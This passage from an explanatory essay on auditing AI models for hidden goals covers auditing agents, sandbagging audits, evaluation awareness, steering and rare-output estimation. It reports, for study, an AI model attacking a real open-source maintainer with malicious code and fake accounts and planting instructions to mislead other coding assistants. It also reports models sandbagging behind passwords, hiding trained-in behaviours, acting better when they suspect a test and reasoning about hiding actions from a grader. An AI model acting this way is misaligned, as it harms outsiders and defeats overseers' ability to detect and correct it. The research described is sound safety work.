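People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used AI agents as auditors in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent identified the same model's objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models.

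Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the behaviour into each model using either documents describing it or example conversations, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. An auditing agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any was right.

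With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write many fragments of text and collects the audited model's continuations, which can reveal what was in the audited model's training data. But the success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models that were trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training.

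Suppose a buyer applies Kaur's likelihood-ratio formula to an agent like this and assumes the agent never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then multiplies the odds of a hidden behaviour by 0.49 for the easier kind of behaviour and by 0.78 for the harder kind. A buyer who started from even odds would still put the chance of a hidden behaviour at 33% or 44%, respectively.

Even that result is generous, because every AuditBench model had something to find, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include models that weren't sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, a second team had caught one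 sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, up from one but still slightly worse than tossing a coin. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, but the team accused four of the five in the first round, so those accusations were very weak evidence of sandbagging.

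Anthropic's own pre-release audit did better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent caught all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. With only three of them tested, the 95% lower limit on the detection rate is 37%.

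Detection rates for planted objectives may not apply to objectives that arise by themselves in training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they gave their models narrow extra training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the network. A natural objective might be spread more widely and be harder to find. It might also be easier to find, because a model that worked out for itself that it should underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging directly into their models, so there was no such reasoning to inspect. The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% came from training choices alone, and nobody knows which choice best resembles ordinary training.

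Most of these audits also reward the auditor for naming a behaviour. Someone who discovers that a model flatters every user has refuted a claim about its behaviour but hasn't shown what goal it is pursuing. Audits of models in use have the same limit. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. This result supports a claim about how those models behave on such tasks, provided they didn't recognise the tasks as tests.

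### What Claude Mythos 5 did

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did something alarming that nobody had trained it to do, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and disabled the cyber safeguards. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

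Mythos 5 had targeted a real person who maintained an open-source project. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to mislead other AI coding assistants. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 actions across all the models in the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

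These actions refute the claim that Mythos 5, at least with those settings, never attacks people outside its task. The reason for the attack was harder to establish, because Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. A model that would never knowingly harm a real person might make the same mistake.

### Replaying the attack with clearer information

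*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replays that could help distinguish a mistake from indifference. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

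From this point, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate runs, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

The clarifications did not make Mythos 5 attack less often, even though after about four of them it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. If it had attacked only because it took the maintainer for a simulation, the clarifications should have stopped it. It attacked in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. By the same calculation that gives a limit for a sample with no failures, its attack rate in that situation was at least 89%, with 95% confidence.

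Adding the clarifications to the summary serves the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun, because the two explanations then predict different behaviour. The results are strong evidence against an honest mistake. But when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 replays, so it was not simply finishing its task regardless of what it was told.

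Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whichever conclusion allowed it to continue with the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers' projects do. Another was that the computer's clock showed 2026, the correct year. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

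This is some indirect evidence for a claim about the model's goals, that completing the task counted for more than avoiding harm to an outsider in this situation. Mythos 5's alignment training may also have affected its answers to direct questions more than its conduct in long tasks, but the institute lacked the training details it would need to check. It can still call the incident an alignment failure without settling the claim about goals, because UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment in terms of behaviour, as whether a model "reliably acts as intended".

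An auditor who only interviewed Mythos 5 would have got the wrong answer. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question, and three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

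### Newer models that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises of the same kind, each offering a chance to attack an outsider. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it didn't, its main reason.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
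| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero mean different things. GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mainly because it predicted the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might attack. OpenAI's two later models in the table attacked more often.

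Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, which is more reassuring. It was tested in 300 runs, three for each exercise. The rule of three gives an upper limit on its attack rate of 1% if the runs were independent, or about 3% if the result depends mainly on the exercise. Both limits apply only to exercises like these.

The exercises also provide little evidence about the unwatched claim, that the model behaves equally well when it sees no sign of a test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was testing its alignment. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked less. They may have attacked less because they were better trained, or because they were better at recognising an alignment test and behaving well in it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*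 (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

In the earlier calculation, the value of a clean record depended on r, the share of tests that the model recognises. If r is close to 1 for Opus 5.5, its 300 clean runs provide almost no evidence about its unwatched behaviour. But r is difficult to measure. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one 45% of the time. The lower figure misses any recognition that the model didn't write down, while the higher one may include suspicions that the question prompted.

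A model's belief that its surroundings are fake can bias the results in the opposite direction. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, the 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence. Mythos 5 had described a real person as simulated, and OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real. A buyer therefore has good reason to give good behaviour less weight if the model suspects a test, but little reason to excuse bad behaviour because the model says its victim is imaginary, since it may say the same in real use.

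### Training on the test

Developers can also make a test less informative by training the model on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model can blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time.

The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, each with a response that declined the unethical option. The rate fell only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much training data lowered it to about 1%. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

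Another dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the model gives thoughtful advice. It produced the same improvement on the dilemmas with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The resulting model also did better on a separate audit, so the training had changed more than its response to one kind of dilemma.

Suppose 90% of well-aligned models and 30% of badly aligned ones would pass a certain test. A pass then triples the odds that a model is well aligned. If training on similar cases raises both pass rates to 99%, a pass no longer changes the odds. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

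Drawing new test cases doesn't solve this problem. A fresh sample was enough to restore the statistical claim when the company reused its 3,000 requests after repairing the filter. New dilemmas from the same source would likewise give a valid limit on how often Sonnet 4 fails dilemmas of that kind. But the dilemmas mattered as a sign of how the model would behave elsewhere, and the training weakened that connection. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training in general "often generalizes poorly".

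A separate audit can also lose its value if developers keep consulting it. Kutasov and colleagues recommend trying many solutions and looking for those that generalise to a held-out test. This is sensible during development, but it raises the same problem as choosing among the company's 20 filters. A supplier who wants to offer the result as assurance therefore needs another test that the developers haven't used.

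AI systems can now do much of this searching, which makes it more important to keep a test that the search never uses. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes agents that propose and try out training methods for fixing alignment failures. Anthropic cautions that tests like the ones used in this work are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

### Reading and altering a model's internal activity

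To find out whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test, researchers can try to suppress the recognition inside the model. They start with its internal activity, the long list of numbers, h, that each layer produces as the model reads a prompt. They record this activity for prompts that clearly come from tests and for others that clearly come from real use, and subtract one average from the other:

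v = (average h for test prompts) − (average h for real prompts).

For a new prompt, they multiply each number in h by the matching number in v and add up the products. A high total means that the activity resembles the activity for tests. This is a simple linear probe. The researchers can also change the activity while the model is working, by replacing h with

h′ = h − c·v,

where c controls the strength of the change. This is called steering. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used it to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, work that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents as its motivating example. Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that part of its good record had depended on recognising them.

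Suppose a model attacks nobody in 300 ordinary test runs but attacks in 30 of 300 runs after steering. The researchers still have to check that the steering didn't create the behaviour, for example by making random changes of the same size. If those changes produce only two or three attacks, a likely reason for the lack of attacks in the ordinary runs is that the model recognised the test.

If the model had still made no attacks after steering, the result would have supported the claim that it doesn't attack when unwatched. Ordinary runs can't support that claim when the model recognises them as tests. The steered result would count only if steering had removed this recognition without damaging the model's abilities, because a model too confused to plan an attack would also make none.

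A probe can also detect the wrong thing. The researchers decide which prompts count as tests, so v may represent the formatting of those prompts rather than the model's belief that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues had a similar problem with deception probes, which correctly flagged deception by one sandbagging model across many tasks but also flagged double negatives written by harmless models.

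In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty reduced the auditing agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those false reports.

Five other internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by about four percentage points for those with the stronger concealment training. The tools were most useful when they gave the agent an idea it could check by asking ordinary questions. In a model trained on documents, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 14 when it also had an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

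Researchers have also built tools that show which concepts a model is using before it writes anything. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, the Jacobian lens. The lens averages how small changes in a middle layer affect the model's later calculations, across many positions in many texts, to produce a fixed translation from the layer's activity to words. The new version leaves out groups of cases that give poor translations, and it picks up intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as an early result.

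This kind of evidence can reveal things that a model's written reasoning omits. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the program grading it, without writing this down. That is closer to evidence about an aim than the action alone would be. But finding a concept inside a model doesn't establish that the model has a related goal, since a model reading a detective novel has to represent theft and deception to follow the plot. To support the claim that it has the goal, researchers would also need to show that changing the supposed goal inside the model changes its choices in many situations, in the way they would expect if the goal were real.

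Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain fully how neural networks work. Lindsey reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may become less informative. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as the basis for production monitors, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

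If a supplier reports that interpretability researchers looked for a hidden goal and found none, the buyer should ask how often those researchers have found goals planted in models, and how often they have wrongly reported hidden goals in harmless ones. The buyer should ask for the same kind of record from a red team.

### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

Probes and lenses work only while a model is processing an input. If a model misbehaves on only one input in ten million, an auditor may never give it such an input, so there will be no suspicious activity to read.

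Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such probabilities with far fewer samples by using the network's weights and internal activity. They studied transformers with one to four layers, using inputs drawn from precisely defined sources. For each source, they estimated how often the model's top choice would be a particular token. Some of these probabilities were as low as one in a billion. The models were small enough to run on billions of inputs, so Wu and Hilton could check their estimates against measured frequencies.

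One approach, importance sampling, used the model's weights to find which changes to an input make the rare token more likely. It then sampled inputs with those changes more often and corrected the final estimate for this oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* later used the same kind of correction with full-size models.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to produce the rare token even once. In a simple version, researchers run the model on ordinary inputs and record the margin, which is the score of the rare token minus the score of its strongest rival. The model chooses the rare token when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin averages −12, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and follows a bell curve. Zero is then five standard deviations above the average, so the probability is

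1 − Φ(5) ≈ 0.00000029,

or about one in 3.5 million. A few thousand inputs would be enough to estimate the average and standard deviation, while plain sampling would need millions to see the token once.

The result is very sensitive to errors in those estimates. If the true standard deviation is 2.6, the probability is about seven times higher. The bell curve may also describe extreme cases poorly, and testing a few thousand ordinary inputs can't reveal whether it does.

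Both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and importance sampling was the better of the two. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, so it would fail on a backdoor triggered only by a valid digital signature, where finding such an input means forging the signature. Extrapolation avoids this search, but it assumes that the rare case is an extreme version of ordinary ones. A backdoor may use a separate mechanism that can't be detected from the margin on ordinary inputs.

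Neither approach gives a guaranteed limit. A compact proof would, but researchers have produced them only for very simple models. A reliable estimate could still support a behaviour claim with a much lower failure rate than sampling can establish. To get such an estimate for the invoice agent, the company would need a mathematical description of the invoices it expects and a precise test for a wrong payment. It would then have an estimate of how often the agent pays wrongly, but it still wouldn't know what the agent is trying to do.
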